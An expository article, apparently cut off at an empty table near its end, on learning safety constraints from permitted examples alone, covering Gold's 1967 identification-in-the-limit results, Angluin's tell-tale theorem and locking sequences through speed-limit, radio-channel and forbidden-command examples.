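# Tell-tale sets: which safety constraints can be learned from permitted examples alone

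## The learning problem: permitted behaviour, examples and guesses

Learning a constraint from permitted examples means working out what a rule forbids by observing only behaviour that obeys it. The problem arises when violations are too dangerous or expensive to stage. For example, an engineer training a robot to keep clear of people would not want to stage collisions to collect data. Roboticists call the task inverse constraint learning. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) defines it as extracting the constraint that an expert implicitly obeys from the expert's safe trajectories and a known reward function, which describes what the expert is trying to achieve. The test cases in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (October 2026) include a quadcopter that has to avoid collisions.

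The mathematics began with the study of language learning. In the 1960s E. Mark Gold set out to define precisely what it means to be "able to speak a language", and asked when a learner could work out a language from example sentences. His theory treats a language as a set of strings, which need not be sentences. The strings can also represent states of a machine or sequences of actions, and the unknown set can be the ones a safety rule allows. In 1980 Dana Angluin found the exact condition for success. Roughly, each candidate rule needs a finite set of permitted examples, called its tell-tale, that no stricter candidate also permits in full. One small example can illustrate all the definitions behind this condition.

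### A driver and a speed limit

Suppose speeds are whole numbers of km/h (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a learner watches a driver who knows the speed limit and never exceeds it. The learner sees the speedometer but no road signs or fines, and has to infer the limit.

The domain is the set of all speeds. The *permitted set* of a constraint is everything in the domain that the constraint allows, so a limit of 50 has the permitted set P₅₀ = {0, 1, …, 50}. In the theory, a constraint is its permitted set, so "at most 50" and "below 51" are the same constraint. A *violation* is anything in the domain outside the permitted set, here 51, 52 and every higher speed.

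The learner is given a *hypothesis class*, a list of candidate permitted sets that is guaranteed to include the true one. For the driver, the obvious class is P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, with one candidate for each possible limit. The class can also include P∞, the set of all speeds, to cover a road with no limit. This research already uses data from such roads. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a driving benchmark that combines HighD, a dataset of vehicle movements on German highways, with the constraint that a car's velocity stay at or below 40 metres per second (144 km/h). According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), those highways have no speed limit.

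Whether a constraint can be learned depends on the whole class of candidates, not on the constraint alone. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) makes this point against several psychologists and philosophers who had missed it. If the class has only one member, a learner that always gives the same answer is always right, however intricate the constraint. Even an infinite class can be learned if no two candidates share an example, because the first observation then identifies the right one. The difficulty comes from the way candidates overlap. Speed limits overlap as much as sets can, since each limit permits every speed that a stricter one permits.

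A computer can only work with an infinite class if the class has a finite description. An *indexed family* is a hypothesis class written as a numbered list, for which one program decides, given any number i and any example x, whether x belongs to candidate i. For the speed limits, the program only has to check whether x ≤ i. (P∞ can be included by listing it first and moving every other candidate down one place.) With such a program, the learner can test any candidate against every example it has seen so far. Some classes, such as the class of all possible sets of speeds, are uncountable, so no numbered list contains all their members. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, still consider the restriction to indexed families mild, because most classes that matter in applications satisfy it.

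### What the learner sees, and when it succeeds

A *positive presentation* of a permitted set is an endless sequence of permitted examples that includes each one at least once, in any order. For a limit of 50, it might begin 30, 30, 42, 0, 17. For a limit of 0, the only positive presentation is 0, 0, 0 and so on. A constraint that forbids everything has no positive presentation, and the theory usually leaves it out. The literature calls a positive presentation a *text*. The definition has not changed since Gold, and *Learning Erasing Equal-Length Relational Pattern Languages in the Limit from Positive Data* (2026) still uses it.

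A *labelled presentation* is an endless sequence that contains every example in the domain, each marked as permitted or forbidden. One might begin with 30 permitted, 70 forbidden, 51 forbidden, 12 permitted. Gold called this an informant. In the abstract of his 1967 paper (reprinted in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography), he asked whether each kind of presentation is "sufficient to determine which of the possible languages is the unknown language".

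After each example the learner names a candidate, but nobody tells it whether the guess is right. *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021) presents the procedure as a game in which a teacher thinks of a set of whole numbers and reveals its members one at a time. The learner guesses {6} after seeing 6, switches to the multiples of 6 after 18, and keeps that guess after 60. The teacher then reveals 14, which is not a multiple of 6, so the learner switches to the even numbers. It keeps this guess after 1002. If the even numbers are the right answer, no later example will change the guess, and the learner will have succeeded without being told.

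Gold's criterion of success, *identification in the limit*, captures this settling down. A learner identifies a hypothesis class in the limit if, for every candidate in the class and every presentation of that candidate, it changes its guess only finitely often and its final guess is correct. The same learner must do this for the whole class, but it may make any finite number of wrong guesses first.

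For the limits P₀, P₁, P₂, …, a simple learner can find the true limit from permitted examples by always guessing the highest speed so far. If the driver's speeds are 30, 42, 38, 50, 47, the guesses are 30, 42, 42, 50, 50. This works for any true limit n. The speed n is permitted, so it appears at some point in the presentation, and from then on the guess stays at n because no higher speed is permitted. The learner changes its guess at most n times, but it cannot know that bound in advance, because n is what it is trying to find.

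### Why a guess that is too lax survives

Suppose the true limit is 50 and, for the moment, that the class also contains rules with a minimum speed. The guesses below differ in the evidence that would show they are wrong.

| Guess | Permitted examples that refute it | Violations that refute it |
|---|---|---|
| at most 40 | 41 to 50 | none |
| between 10 and 60 | 0 to 9 | 51 to 60 |
| at most 60 | none | 51 to 60 |
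| at most 50 (correct) | none | none |

When the limit is 50, a learner that guesses 40 will eventually see the driver do 45, which rules out that guess. A learner that guesses 60 will only see speeds up to 50, all of which fit its guess. The rows for 50 and 60 are the same in the column for permitted examples, so a learner that has only those examples cannot tell the two limits apart.

The pattern holds for every kind of constraint. Let P be the true permitted set and G a wrong guess. If P has a member that G lacks, that member appears in every positive presentation of P and refutes G. Otherwise G contains all of P and, since it is wrong, something more, so no permitted example will ever contradict it. The only wrong guesses that can survive forever are therefore those that properly contain P. A learner who makes such a guess *overgeneralises*. Labelled examples would correct the error,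 as *On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) observes, because some member of G outside P would eventually appear labelled "forbidden".

Examples of permitted behaviour can correct a guess that is too strict, but not one that is too permissive, which is the more dangerous error for a safety constraint. If the true speed limit is 50 and a system assumes it is 40, the system will drive too slowly until it sees a careful driver go faster. If it assumes 60, it will break the limit, and watching a careful driver will not correct the error.

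The obvious remedy is to prefer strict guesses. The highest-speed learner always picks the strictest limit that fits the data, so its guess is never above the true limit. It is harder to tell whether a given class allows such a strategy, and whether the strategy ever reaches the right answer.

### What the model assumes

Most of the model's assumptions make the learner's task easier. An impossibility result still holds without these assumptions, because if no learner can succeed with their help, none can succeed without it. A possibility result may not carry over to a real learner, because success may depend on help that the real learner will not get.

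The domain has to be countable, because no sequence can list every real number. A learner that fails with whole-number limits will still fail when fractional limits are added, but one that succeeds with whole-number limits may not succeed with fractional ones.

We assume that the true rule is in the class and that the examples contain no errors. Both assumptions can easily fail with recorded traffic. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes trials with speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, which are closer to the legal limits in most countries than the benchmark's 40. In many of the scenarios, the car's initial speed, taken from the recordings, was already above 35, so the violation rate there was 1 whatever the car did next. A learner that treated those recordings as demonstrations of a limit of 35 metres per second would have had violations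 among its "permitted" examples, and a learner whose class included no limit above 35 would have had no correct candidate. If a rule can't be learned even under these assumptions, there is therefore little hope of learning it when they fail, but a proof that it can be learned under them does not cover that case.

A positive presentation must eventually include every permitted example, so the driver must at some time drive at each permitted speed, including the limit. If the limit is 50 but the driver uses only the speeds up to 45, the result is a positive presentation of P₄₅, and the highest-speed learner will settle permanently on 45. This error is on the safe side, since the learned limit is too low. Possibility results depend on the driver exploring the whole permitted set, whereas impossibility results show that learning fails even with such a driver.

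There is no deadline, and the learner's memory is unlimited. Johnson shows how much the missing deadline matters. Suppose the candidates include speed limits of 50 and 60, and the learner must identify the right one after n observations. If the first n speeds are all 50 or less, they fit both limits, so whichever one the learner guesses, the driver's actual limit could be the other. The same argument works for any fixed n, so "identifiable in the limit" doesn't guarantee a correct answer by any particular time. A class that is not identifiable can't be learned reliably even with unlimited time.

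The learner also receives no signal that it has finished. If the largest of a thousand observations is 50, the limit could still be 51. Lange and colleagues note that in general it is undecidable whether the learner has reached its final guess. The criterion does not require the learner to detect when its guess is right, so failing to meet it is serious. Even if the learner meets it, an engineer cannot tell when it has become safe to rely on the guess.

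One requirement, however, makes the learner's task harder, because the learner must succeed on every presentation, including sequences that no real driver would produce. If a driver has driven at exactly 50 a million times and never at 51, most people would conclude that 51 is forbidden. That does not follow in Gold's model, because a presentation of P₅₁ may not include 51 in its first million steps. Shafer counts this among the model's main shortcomings (it ignores frequencies, so a speed's absence from the examples is never evidence that it is forbidden) and gives it as a reason to move to probabilistic definitions of learning. Johnson makes the related complaint that an impossibility proof may rest entirely on abnormal sequences, in which case it has little bearing on learners that meet only normal ones. The requirement therefore weakens impossibility results and strengthens possibility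 results, which hold for abnormal sequences too.

Permitted examples alone are enough to learn the class P₀, P₁, P₂, …, but not once P∞, the case with no limit, is added. On a road without a limit, the highest-speed learner keeps revising its guess forever. A learner that switches to "no limit" after seeing, say, a speed of 200 is wrong if the limit is 200, and no later example will correct it. Gold's 1967 theorem shows that every other strategy fails too. With labelled examples, a learner can succeed on the larger class by guessing "no limit" until it sees a violation, and after that guessing one less than the lowest violation so far. The general question is which classes of constraints can be learned from permitted examples alone.

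## 1967: what permitted examples alone cannot teach

Gold built his model to investigate, in words that Lange and colleagues quote, how the ability to speak a language "can be achieved artificially". People can't write down all the rules they follow when they speak, so a machine has to work them out from examples. Many safety rules are also hard to write down in full, since a careful driver obeys far more of them than he could list.

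Gold circulated a first version of his paper at the RAND Corporation in 1964 and published *Language identification in the limit* in 1967. Scholz (2004), in *Gold’s theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition*, sets two of its theorems side by side. In the terms used here, they come to this:

- From labelled presentations, every indexed family is identifiable in the limit. (Gold stated this for one very large family, but his proof works for all of them.)
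- From positive presentations, no *superfinite* class is identifiable in the limit. A class is superfinite if it contains every finite set and at least one infinite set.

### With labels, guess the first candidate that fits

For labelled examples, Gold used a learner he called identification by enumeration. After each example, the learner searches the numbered list of candidates from the top and guesses the first one that agrees with every label so far. The search always ends because the true candidate is on the list and agrees with every label.

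The learner's guesses eventually settle on the true permitted set P. Suppose P first appears on the list at number k. Each of the k − 1 candidates before it differs from P on at least one example. A labelled presentation contains every example in the domain, so the labels eventually rule out all k − 1 of them. The learner then guesses number k, and no later label can contradict that guess. Because the learner only moves down the list, it changes its guess at most k − 1 times.

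Suppose the list for the speed limits runs "no limit", 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the true limit is 50.

| New label | First candidate that fits all labels so far |
|---|---|
| 30 permitted | no limit |
| 70 forbidden | limit 30 |
| 51 forbidden | limit 30 |
| 12 permitted | limit 30 |
| 50 permitted | limit 50 |

The order of the list affects the number of wrong guesses but not the final result. If 60 comes before 50 on the list, the label "51 forbidden" rules out 60.

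Without the forbidden examples, the proof fails at one step. A candidate that properly contains P differs from P only on violations, which the learner no longer sees, so it can never rule that candidate out. If "no limit" is first on the list, the learner guesses it after the first observation and never changes its guess.

A better order can sometimes help. If the list contains only the limits 0, 1, 2, … in that order, the first candidate that fits is always the highest speed observed so far, so the procedure becomes the highest-speed learner, which finds every limit. But if the class also includes "no limit", that candidate must have a place on the list, say the hundredth. Only 99 limits can come before it, and the learner will never guess any of the others, because "no limit" fits every observation and comes first.

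### Why every learner fails on "some limit or none"

That argument covers only learners that work through a list, but Gold's theorem covers all learners. The speed limits show why, if we take the class to be "limit n" for every n, plus "no limit".

If a learner identifies every limit P₀, P₁, P₂ and so on, it will fail on the following sequence of speeds.

1. Show the speed 0 again and again. Continued forever, this would be a positive presentation of P₀, which the learner identifies, so at some point it must guess "limit 0". Stop there.
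2. Show 1, then 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. A limit of 1 permits everything shown so far, including the zeros of the previous stage. Continued forever, the whole sequence would therefore be a positive presentation of P₁, and at some point the learner must guess "limit 1". Stop there.
3. Show 2, then cycle through 0, 1 and 2 until the learner guesses "limit 2". Carry on in the same way with 3, 4 and every later speed.

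Each stage ends after finitely many observations, so every speed eventually appears, and the complete sequence is a positive presentation of "no limit". The learner guesses limit 0, later limit 1, later limit 2, and so on without end. Because it never settles on one guess, it fails to identify "no limit". A learner that succeeds on every limit must therefore fail when there is none, so no learner can identify the whole class.

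The sequence depends on the learner. The highest-speed learner passes each stage as soon as the new speed appears, so its sequence is 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and it never stops revising. For the learner that switches to "no limit" on seeing 200, the stage for 200 never ends, so the sequence becomes a positive presentation of P₂₀₀, on which its guess stays wrong. Scholz calls the imaginary learners with these two faults Cautious Connie and Bold Bonnie, and writes that every strategy has one fault or the other.

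A cleverer learner might treat the absence of certain examples as evidence. Johnson mentions one such bias, which is to return to a stricter guess if a thousand examples include nothing that only the laxer guess permits. For speeds, the learner could guess "no limit" whenever a new highest speed has appeared within the last thousand observations, and otherwise guess the highest speed so far. It finds every true limit, because new highest speeds eventually stop appearing and the learner settles on the highest one a thousand observations later. It also guesses correctly on 0, 1, 2, 3, …, the simplest presentation of "no limit". But if the driver holds each speed for 1,001 observations before moving up by one, the learner alternates between "no limit" and some particular limit forever.

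More computing power does not help. Gold required his learners to be computer programs, but the construction works against any function from finite sequences of examples to guesses, computable or not.

Johnson proves the theorem in this general form, for any class that contains an infinite chain of candidates, each a proper subset of the next, and their union. Gold's own version does not cover the speed limits, because their class is not superfinite. The set {30}, for example, is finite but is not a speed limit. Gold's version follows from the general one. If a class contains every finite set and an infinite set with members a₁, a₂, a₃, …, then {a₁}, {a₁, a₂}, {a₁, a₂, a₃} and so on form the chain, and the infinite set is their union. In both versions, no finite collection of examples distinguishes the union from every candidate properly inside it. Angluin later built this fact into her tell-tale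 condition.

### What one violation adds

Either of two simple changes makes the speed limits learnable. We can remove "no limit" from the class, after which the highest-speed learner succeeds, or we can keep "no limit" and add a single labelled violation.

Suppose the learner sees permitted speeds as before, but if there is a limit, someone at some point also reports one forbidden speed. The learner guesses "no limit" until the report arrives and from then on guesses the highest permitted speed seen so far. If the true limit is 50, the report might be "90 is forbidden". This gives little information about where the limit lies, but it rules out "no limit", which permitted speeds alone could never do. After the report, the learner guesses correctly once 50 has appeared among the permitted speeds. If there is no limit, no report ever arrives and the learner keeps guessing "no limit", which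 is correct.

The repair works only if the report arrives. If the informant forgets to send it, the learner will keep guessing "no limit" on a road with a limit of 50, which is the dangerous mistake. For some classes, one violation is also not enough.

### Which classes fail

Gold tested his two kinds of presentation on a series of classes, each contained in the next. Several come from the theory of grammars. A *regular* set is one that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. A *context-free* set can also require nesting of any depth, as with matching brackets, and the grammar of a *context-sensitive* set can include rules that apply only in certain surroundings. Two larger classes come from the theory of computation. A set is *primitive recursive* if membership can be decided by a program in which the number of rounds of each loop is fixed before the loop starts, and *recursive*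 if it can be decided by any program that always halts.

| Class of permitted sets | Identifiable from permitted examples alone | Identifiable from labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| all finite sets | yes | yes |
| all finite sets and one infinite regular set | no | yes |
| all regular sets | no | yes |
| all context-free sets | no | yes |
| all context-sensitive sets | no | yes |
| all primitive recursive sets | no | yes |
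| all recursive sets | no | no |

The column for permitted examples changes from "yes" to "no" when a single infinite set joins the finite ones. All the larger classes then fail too, because a learner for a larger class would also learn any class inside it. The regular sets, for example, include infinite sets as well as every finite set, since a machine can store a finite list. The psychologist Brian MacWhinney wrote that finite-state grammars, which generate the regular sets, are known to be learnable from positive evidence. Scholz corrects him and assumes he meant finite languages.

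With labelled examples, learning first fails at the class of all recursive sets. No program can produce a list that contains only deciding programs and covers every recursive set, so the guess-the-first learner has no list to work through. Gold proved that no other computable learner can learn this class either.

The learner for finite sets guesses exactly the set of examples it has seen. Once every member has appeared, the guess is right and stays right. As a safety policy, this is a whitelist that forbids any action the learner has not yet seen. It satisfies Gold's criterion without ever generalising. If the permitted set has a billion members, the guess is wrong until all billion have appeared.

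### Gold's ways out for children

The regular sets cannot be learned from permitted examples alone. This was awkward for linguists, who thought that human languages needed grammars at least as powerful as those of the regular sets, because children do learn human languages. According to *Hypothesizing an algorithm from one example*, Gold pointed out the conflict with studies by the psycholinguist David McNeill, who had found that children learn largely from positive examples and tend to ignore corrections.

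Gold concluded that if identification in the limit is a fair model of learning, at least one of three things must be true. Each has a counterpart in the driver's case.

The class of possible human languages may be much smaller than the grammars of the time suggested. In particular, if it contains any infinite language, it cannot contain every finite one. For the driver, this corresponds to knowing in advance that every road has a limit.

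Children may receive *hidden negative evidence*, meaning corrections that observers do not recognise, such as when an utterance fails to get the response the child wanted. For the driver, a hoot from another car might be the one report of a forbidden speed.

*Restricted presentations.* Perhaps children don't meet sentences in any order whatever, and the absence of a sentence from a certain context tells them something. Suppose a driver who has a limit is certain to reach it within the first thousand observations. The learner can then guess that the limit is the highest speed in those thousand, and switch to "no limit" if a higher one ever appears. This succeeds on the whole class, including "no limit", without the learner seeing a single violation.

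Gold also proved a much stronger result about restricted presentations, which Johnson lists as an anomaly. If a primitive recursive program generates the sequence of examples, and the learner may answer with any program that lists the permitted set, then even the class of all sets that a program can list becomes identifiable. This class is larger than any in the table. The learner can go through the possible generating programs and guess the first whose output matches the sequence so far. A wrong program eventually produces a wrong next example, so permitted examples alone can refute it. In effect, the learner finds out how the teacher chooses examples. If the learner must instead answer with a program that decides which examples are permitted, the superfinite classes again cannot be identified. Johnson sees no interesting psychological interpretation of the anomaly, and a human driver is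 also unlikely to generate examples as a primitive recursive program would.

### The dispute over innate grammar

Many readers took only the first way out of the theorem, and took it further than Gold had. They argued that if nothing restricts the languages a child can consider, the class is superfinite, and the child cannot learn its language from sentences alone. Since children do learn, with little useful correction, they concluded that something innate must restrict the class from the start. Pullum and Scholz (2002) object that crediting Gold with a proof that general-purpose learning cannot succeed "grossly overstates" his result, though they leave open whether someone else might prove it.

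Some critics of the innateness argument raised the wrong objections. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie each proposed a way children might learn. Prinz suggested that they predict what adults will say and treat failed predictions as negative evidence, while Cowie thought that general preferences among hypotheses would be enough. Johnson answers that the theorem covers every learner, including those with such habits, as the thousand-observation learner illustrates. Scholz adds that the absence of an expression from what a learner hears is often misleading. For example, a learner who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in one clause should not conclude that grammar forbids the combination.

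Johnson's own objection is that the argument uses "learn" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a learner must arrive at exactly the right language from every possible presentation, but may take any amount of time. In the everyday sense, nearly all normal children in normal surroundings acquire something close enough to the language around them by about age five. Gold's impossibility result uses the first sense and the observation that children succeed uses the second, so the two do not conflict. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's, which implies that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic. Calculators work anyway, because the truths they miss do not come up in use. He also notes that Gold's model does not represent innateness, so even a sound argument for restrictions on the class of languages would not show where those restrictions come from.

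Scholz reaches a similar conclusion by listing assumptions that one could deny: that children learn by testing hypotheses, that they receive only sentences, and that they end up with a grammar that generates exactly the target language. Denying the first seems weaker than denying the others, because Gold's proof assumes nothing about how a learner arrives at its guesses. It therefore also applies to a child who sets innate switches instead of testing hypotheses, unless the switches also reduce the number of possible languages.

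Chater and Vitányi (2007), in *'Ideal learning' of natural language*, show how much depends on requiring the learner to succeed on every presentation. They assume that a partly random computable process produces the sentences, and they study a learner that always prefers the shortest program able to reproduce the data. With high probability, this learner comes to predict the language and judge which sentences are grammatical, to any desired accuracy, from positive examples alone. It avoids overgeneralising because when an over-lax grammar predicts a type of sentence that never occurs, the absence counts against that grammar. However, no computer can carry out the learner's calculations, and the proof sets no bound on the amount of data. Yang and Piantadosi (2022), in *One model for the learning of language*, give a more practical demonstration, in which a general-purpose learning program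 acquired key pieces of natural language from relatively few sentences. This is compatible with Gold's theorem, which rules out a guarantee for all presentations but not success on some.

These replies carry less weight for safety constraints. Children are known to learn language, and the debate is about how they do it, so a theorem about freakish sequences of sentences can seem irrelevant. An engineer who trains a machine on permitted behaviour does not start out knowing that it will learn the constraint, and may want a guarantee for unusual sequences most of all. Ordinary behaviour can also mislead a learner, as when a driver stays at or below 50 for years on a road without a limit. If the engineer cannot obtain examples of violations or control the order of the examples, the remaining option is to narrow the class of candidate constraints.

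## 1975 to 1980: the tell-tale theorem and its proof

Gold's theorem shows that some classes are too large to learn from permitted examples, but it leaves open which smaller classes can be learned. Lange and colleagues suspect that his results made the subject unattractive at first. In 1980, Dana Angluin's *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* gave the exact boundary between classes that can be learned and classes that can't. Her theorem makes it possible to answer the question by checking which candidates lie inside which others, without considering all possible learners. Its proof uses a fact about successful learners that the computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum had established in 1975.

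### Locking sequences

Suppose the highest-speed learner has seen 30, 42 and 50 on a road with a limit of 50. It now guesses 50, and no further permitted speed can change that guess. The sequence 30, 42, 50 has locked the learner onto the right answer. In general, a *locking sequence* for a learner on a permitted set P is a finite sequence of examples such that

- every example in the sequence belongs to P,
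- the learner guesses P at the end of it, and
- the guess stays the same whatever further examples from P follow, in any number and any order.

The definition puts no restriction on what the learner does if a violation turns up.

Different learners have different locking sequences on the same set. The thousand-observation learner still guesses "no limit" after 30, 42, 50, because the highest speed is so recent, and it locks only after a thousand more speeds of at most 50. On the set of all speeds, this learner has no locking sequence, because after any finite sequence, a thousand repetitions of the speed 0 will make it guess a particular limit. Yet it correctly guesses "no limit" throughout the presentation 0, 1, 2, 3, …. A learner can therefore succeed on one presentation of a set without having a locking sequence on it, but the Blums showed that a locking sequence is necessary for success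 on every presentation.

The proof is by contradiction, and *The tolerant learning hierarchy for c.e. sets* (Cipriani, Ritter and San Mauro, 2026) gives a full modern version. Suppose a learner identifies P from every positive presentation but has no locking sequence on P. Then, whenever the learner guesses P after a finite sequence of permitted examples, some further finite run of permitted examples makes it change its guess. Such runs can keep the learner from ever settling on P. Take any positive presentation x₁, x₂, x₃, … of P and build a new one from it.

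1. Show x₁. If the learner now guesses P, add a run of examples from P that makes it change its guess. If it guesses anything else, add nothing.
2. Show x₂, and again add a run that dislodges the learner if it guesses P.
3. Carry on in the same way with x₃, x₄ and all the rest.

The new sequence contains every xₙ and nothing outside P, so it is a positive presentation of P. At each stage the learner makes a wrong guess, either right after xₙ or when the added run makes it abandon a correct guess. It therefore never settles on P, which contradicts the assumption that it identifies P.

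Unlike Gold's proof, which switches from one candidate to another, this proof stays with P, so it applies to any class, even one with a single member.

A successful learner may never reach a locking sequence on some presentations. For example, a learner that only has to identify "no limit" could always guess it, except for guessing "limit 0" once, when the speeds first depart from 0, 1, 2, 3, …. It makes at most one mistake on any presentation. The sequence 5, 5 locks this learner, but it is never locked if the speeds run 0, 1, 2, 3, …, because a departure could still come at any time. Angluin's proof only needs some locking sequence to exist.

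### The definition of a tell-tale

A locking sequence is specific to one learner. Lange and colleagues explain the step from there to Angluin's idea by saying that the order of the examples in the sequence should not matter, only which examples it contains. For instance, 50, 30, 42 and 30, 42, 50 have the same effect on the highest-speed learner. Angluin looked for finite sets of examples that would work for any learner.

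A *tell-tale* of a candidate P is a finite subset T of P such that no candidate in the class that contains T is a proper subset of P. Angluin made this part of what she called Condition 1. Lange and colleagues report that she phrased it in terms of proper subsets, as here, but they use an equivalent form, in which any candidate that contains T and is a subset of P must equal P.

For speed limits, {50} is a tell-tale of "at most 50", since every stricter limit forbids 50. The definition excludes little else, as adding other constraints to the class shows.

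| Other candidate | Does it permit 50? | How it relates to "at most 50" | Is {50} still a tell-tale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| at most 40 | no | lies properly inside | yes |
| at most 60 | yes | properly contains it | yes |
| between 20 and 70 | yes | neither contains the other | yes |
| between 40 and 50 | yes | lies properly inside | no |

Only the last rule prevents {50} from being a tell-tale, because it is stricter than "at most 50" and still permits 50. If the class contains all rules with a minimum and a maximum, {0, 50} is a tell-tale instead, because any such rule that permits both 0 and 50 also permits every speed between them.

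A tell-tale T of P keeps the learner from guessing P when the true rule is stricter. If the true set lay properly inside P, at least one member of T would be a violation, so the whole of T could never appear. Once every member of T has appeared, the learner can guess P without that risk. It needs no such protection against other wrong guesses, because permitted examples eventually contradict them.

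Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On Characterizations for Language Generation*, informally describe a tell-tale as a "fingerprint" that distinguishes a set from every other set containing the tell-tale. Their formal definition is Angluin's, but the informal description is too strong if taken literally. No collection of speeds up to 50, including the speed 50 alone, distinguishes a limit of 50 from a limit of 60.

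A few facts follow from the definition. A finite candidate is its own tell-tale, because nothing properly inside it can contain all of it, so only infinite candidates can lack one. If T is a tell-tale of P, adding more examples from P gives another tell-tale. T also remains a tell-tale when other candidates are removed from the class, but it may stop being one when candidates are added, as happened with "between 40 and 50".

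A candidate P also has a tell-tale if only finitely many other candidates lie properly inside it. Each of these stricter candidates forbids some example that P permits. Taking one such example for each gives a finite set that no stricter candidate fully contains, so the set is a tell-tale for P. Every finite class therefore passes the test, however complicated its rules.

### One example can be enough

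An infinite candidate may have infinitely many stricter candidates inside it and still have a very small tell-tale. Suppose a rule allows a device on a shared radio channel to transmit only at every i-th tick of a clock. With the ticks numbered from 1, the permitted set is the multiples of i, so for i = 6 it is {6, 12, 18, …}. The class contains one such set for each i = 1, 2, 3, …, and the learner has to find i by watching when the device transmits.

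The multiples of 6 properly contain the multiples of 12, of 18, of 24 and so on, but none of those sets contains 6, so {6} is a tell-tale of the multiples of 6. More generally, {i} is a tell-tale of the multiples of i. If the multiples of j include i, then j divides i, so they include every multiple of i and cannot be a proper subset of the multiples of i.

The set {12, 18} is a tell-tale of the multiples of 6, because the only numbers that divide both 12 and 18 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the multiples of each of these include all the multiples of 6. The set {12} is not a tell-tale, because the multiples of 12 also contain 12 and are a stricter constraint than the multiples of 6.

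### Two classes that fail

In the class "some limit or none", each limit n has the tell-tale {n}, but "no limit" has none. Every finite set of speeds has a highest member, and a limit at that speed permits the whole set while being stricter than "no limit". For example, a limit of 200 permits every speed in {12, 47, 200}. The set of all speeds, like the set of multiples of 6, contains infinitely many stricter candidates, but in this case no finite set of examples excludes them all.

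Gold's original theorem follows just as quickly. If a class contains every finite set and one infinite set, then any finite subset T of the infinite set is also in the class. Since T contains itself and is a proper subset of the infinite set, it cannot be a tell-tale for that set, so the infinite set has no tell-tale.

*A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) gives another failing class, which translates easily into a safety rule. A machine accepts commands numbered 0, 1, 2, …, and at most one of them is forbidden. The candidates are "nothing is forbidden" and, for each n, "only n is forbidden". Any finite set of commands leaves out some n, so "only n is forbidden" permits the whole set and is stricter than "nothing is forbidden". The laxest candidate, "nothing is forbidden", therefore again has no tell-tale.

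Charikar and colleagues also show directly how to defeat a learner on this class. An adversary presents the commands in order but withholds command 0 until the learner guesses that only 0 is forbidden. The adversary then presents 0 and withholds another command that has not yet appeared, say 100, until the learner guesses that only 100 is forbidden, and so on. If the learner at some stage never makes the expected guess, the withheld command never appears, and the learner fails on the rule that forbids only that command. If the learner always makes the expected guess, every command eventually appears, so nothing is forbidden, but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

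The version of Gold's theorem that Johnson proved doesn't cover this class, because it requires an infinite chain of candidates, each inside the next. None of the rules "only n is forbidden" contains another, so no chain here has more than two members. Cipriani and colleagues show that whenever a candidate lacks a tell-tale, the stricter candidates responsible include either an infinite chain, as with the speed limits, or an infinite collection in which none contains another, as with the commands.

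### Why every learnable class has tell-tales

Angluin's theorem has two halves. One is that a class without tell-tales defeats every learner, and this is where locking sequences come in.

Suppose a learner identifies every candidate in a class, and let P be any of them. The learner has a locking sequence on P, and we let T be the set of examples in it. T is finite and lies inside P, so it is a tell-tale of P unless some candidate Q contains T and lies properly inside P.

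Suppose such a Q exists. Since Q contains every example in the locking sequence, some positive presentation of Q begins with that sequence and then lists all of Q. At the end of the locking sequence, the learner guesses P. Every later example comes from Q, and therefore from P, so the guess never changes. This contradicts the assumption that the learner identifies Q. So no such Q exists, and T is a tell-tale.

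In the road example, a learner that identified "no limit" would have a locking sequence for it, and that sequence would have a highest speed, say 200. A driver on a road with a limit of 200 could produce the same sequence, and the learner would then guess "no limit" on that road forever.

The argument also shows which part of an unlearnable class causes the failure, which helps in repairing the class. If the engineer knows that no legal limit exceeds 130, the class contains only the limits from 0 to 130 and "no limit". Then {131} is a tell-tale of "no limit", and a single observation of 131 shows that the road has no limit. If a driver on a road without a limit never exceeds 130, the learner will keep guessing a limit, but this error is on the safe side.

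Adding "no limit" to the limits 0, 1, 2, … as a precaution makes a learnable class unlearnable. Charikar and colleagues contrast this with the standard statistical theory of classification, in which the union of two learnable classes is always learnable.

### Why tell-tales are enough

For the other half, suppose every candidate has a tell-tale. Write the class as a list C₁, C₂, C₃, … and choose a tell-tale T₁, T₂, T₃, … for each candidate. After each example, Angluin's learner searches the list from the top and guesses the first candidate that

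- contains every example so far, and
- has a tell-tale whose members have all appeared.

If no candidate on the list qualifies, the learner makes an arbitrary temporary guess. The tell-tale requirement replaces the violations that Gold's learner for labelled examples used.

Let P be the true set, and let k be its first position on the list. Tₖ is a finite subset of P, so all its members eventually appear. From then on Cₖ always qualifies, because every example belongs to P, so the learner never chooses a candidate further down the list. Only the k − 1 earlier candidates could prevent it from settling on Cₖ. Each earlier candidate Cⱼ is wrong in one of two ways.

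If Cⱼ lacks some member of P, that member eventually appears as an example. The learner then permanently rules out Cⱼ, because Cⱼ doesn't contain every example seen so far.

If Cⱼ properly contains P, no permitted example will ever contradict it. But Tⱼ cannot lie entirely inside P, because P would then be a candidate that contains Tⱼ and lies properly inside Cⱼ, which the definition of a tell-tale forbids. So Tⱼ has a member that violates the true rule. That member never appears among the permitted examples, so the learner never adopts Cⱼ.

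After finitely many examples, then, Cₖ qualifies and no earlier candidate does. The learner guesses Cₖ from that point on, which completes the proof.

### The learner on the multiples of 6

For the radio rules, the candidates are ordered i = 1, 2, 3, …, and each has the tell-tale {i}. The learner guesses the multiples of i when i has appeared and divides every number so far. Suppose the true rule is i = 6 and the device transmits at ticks 18, 12, 30, 6 and 24.

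| New example | Values of i that fit all examples so far | Those whose tell-tale has appeared | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
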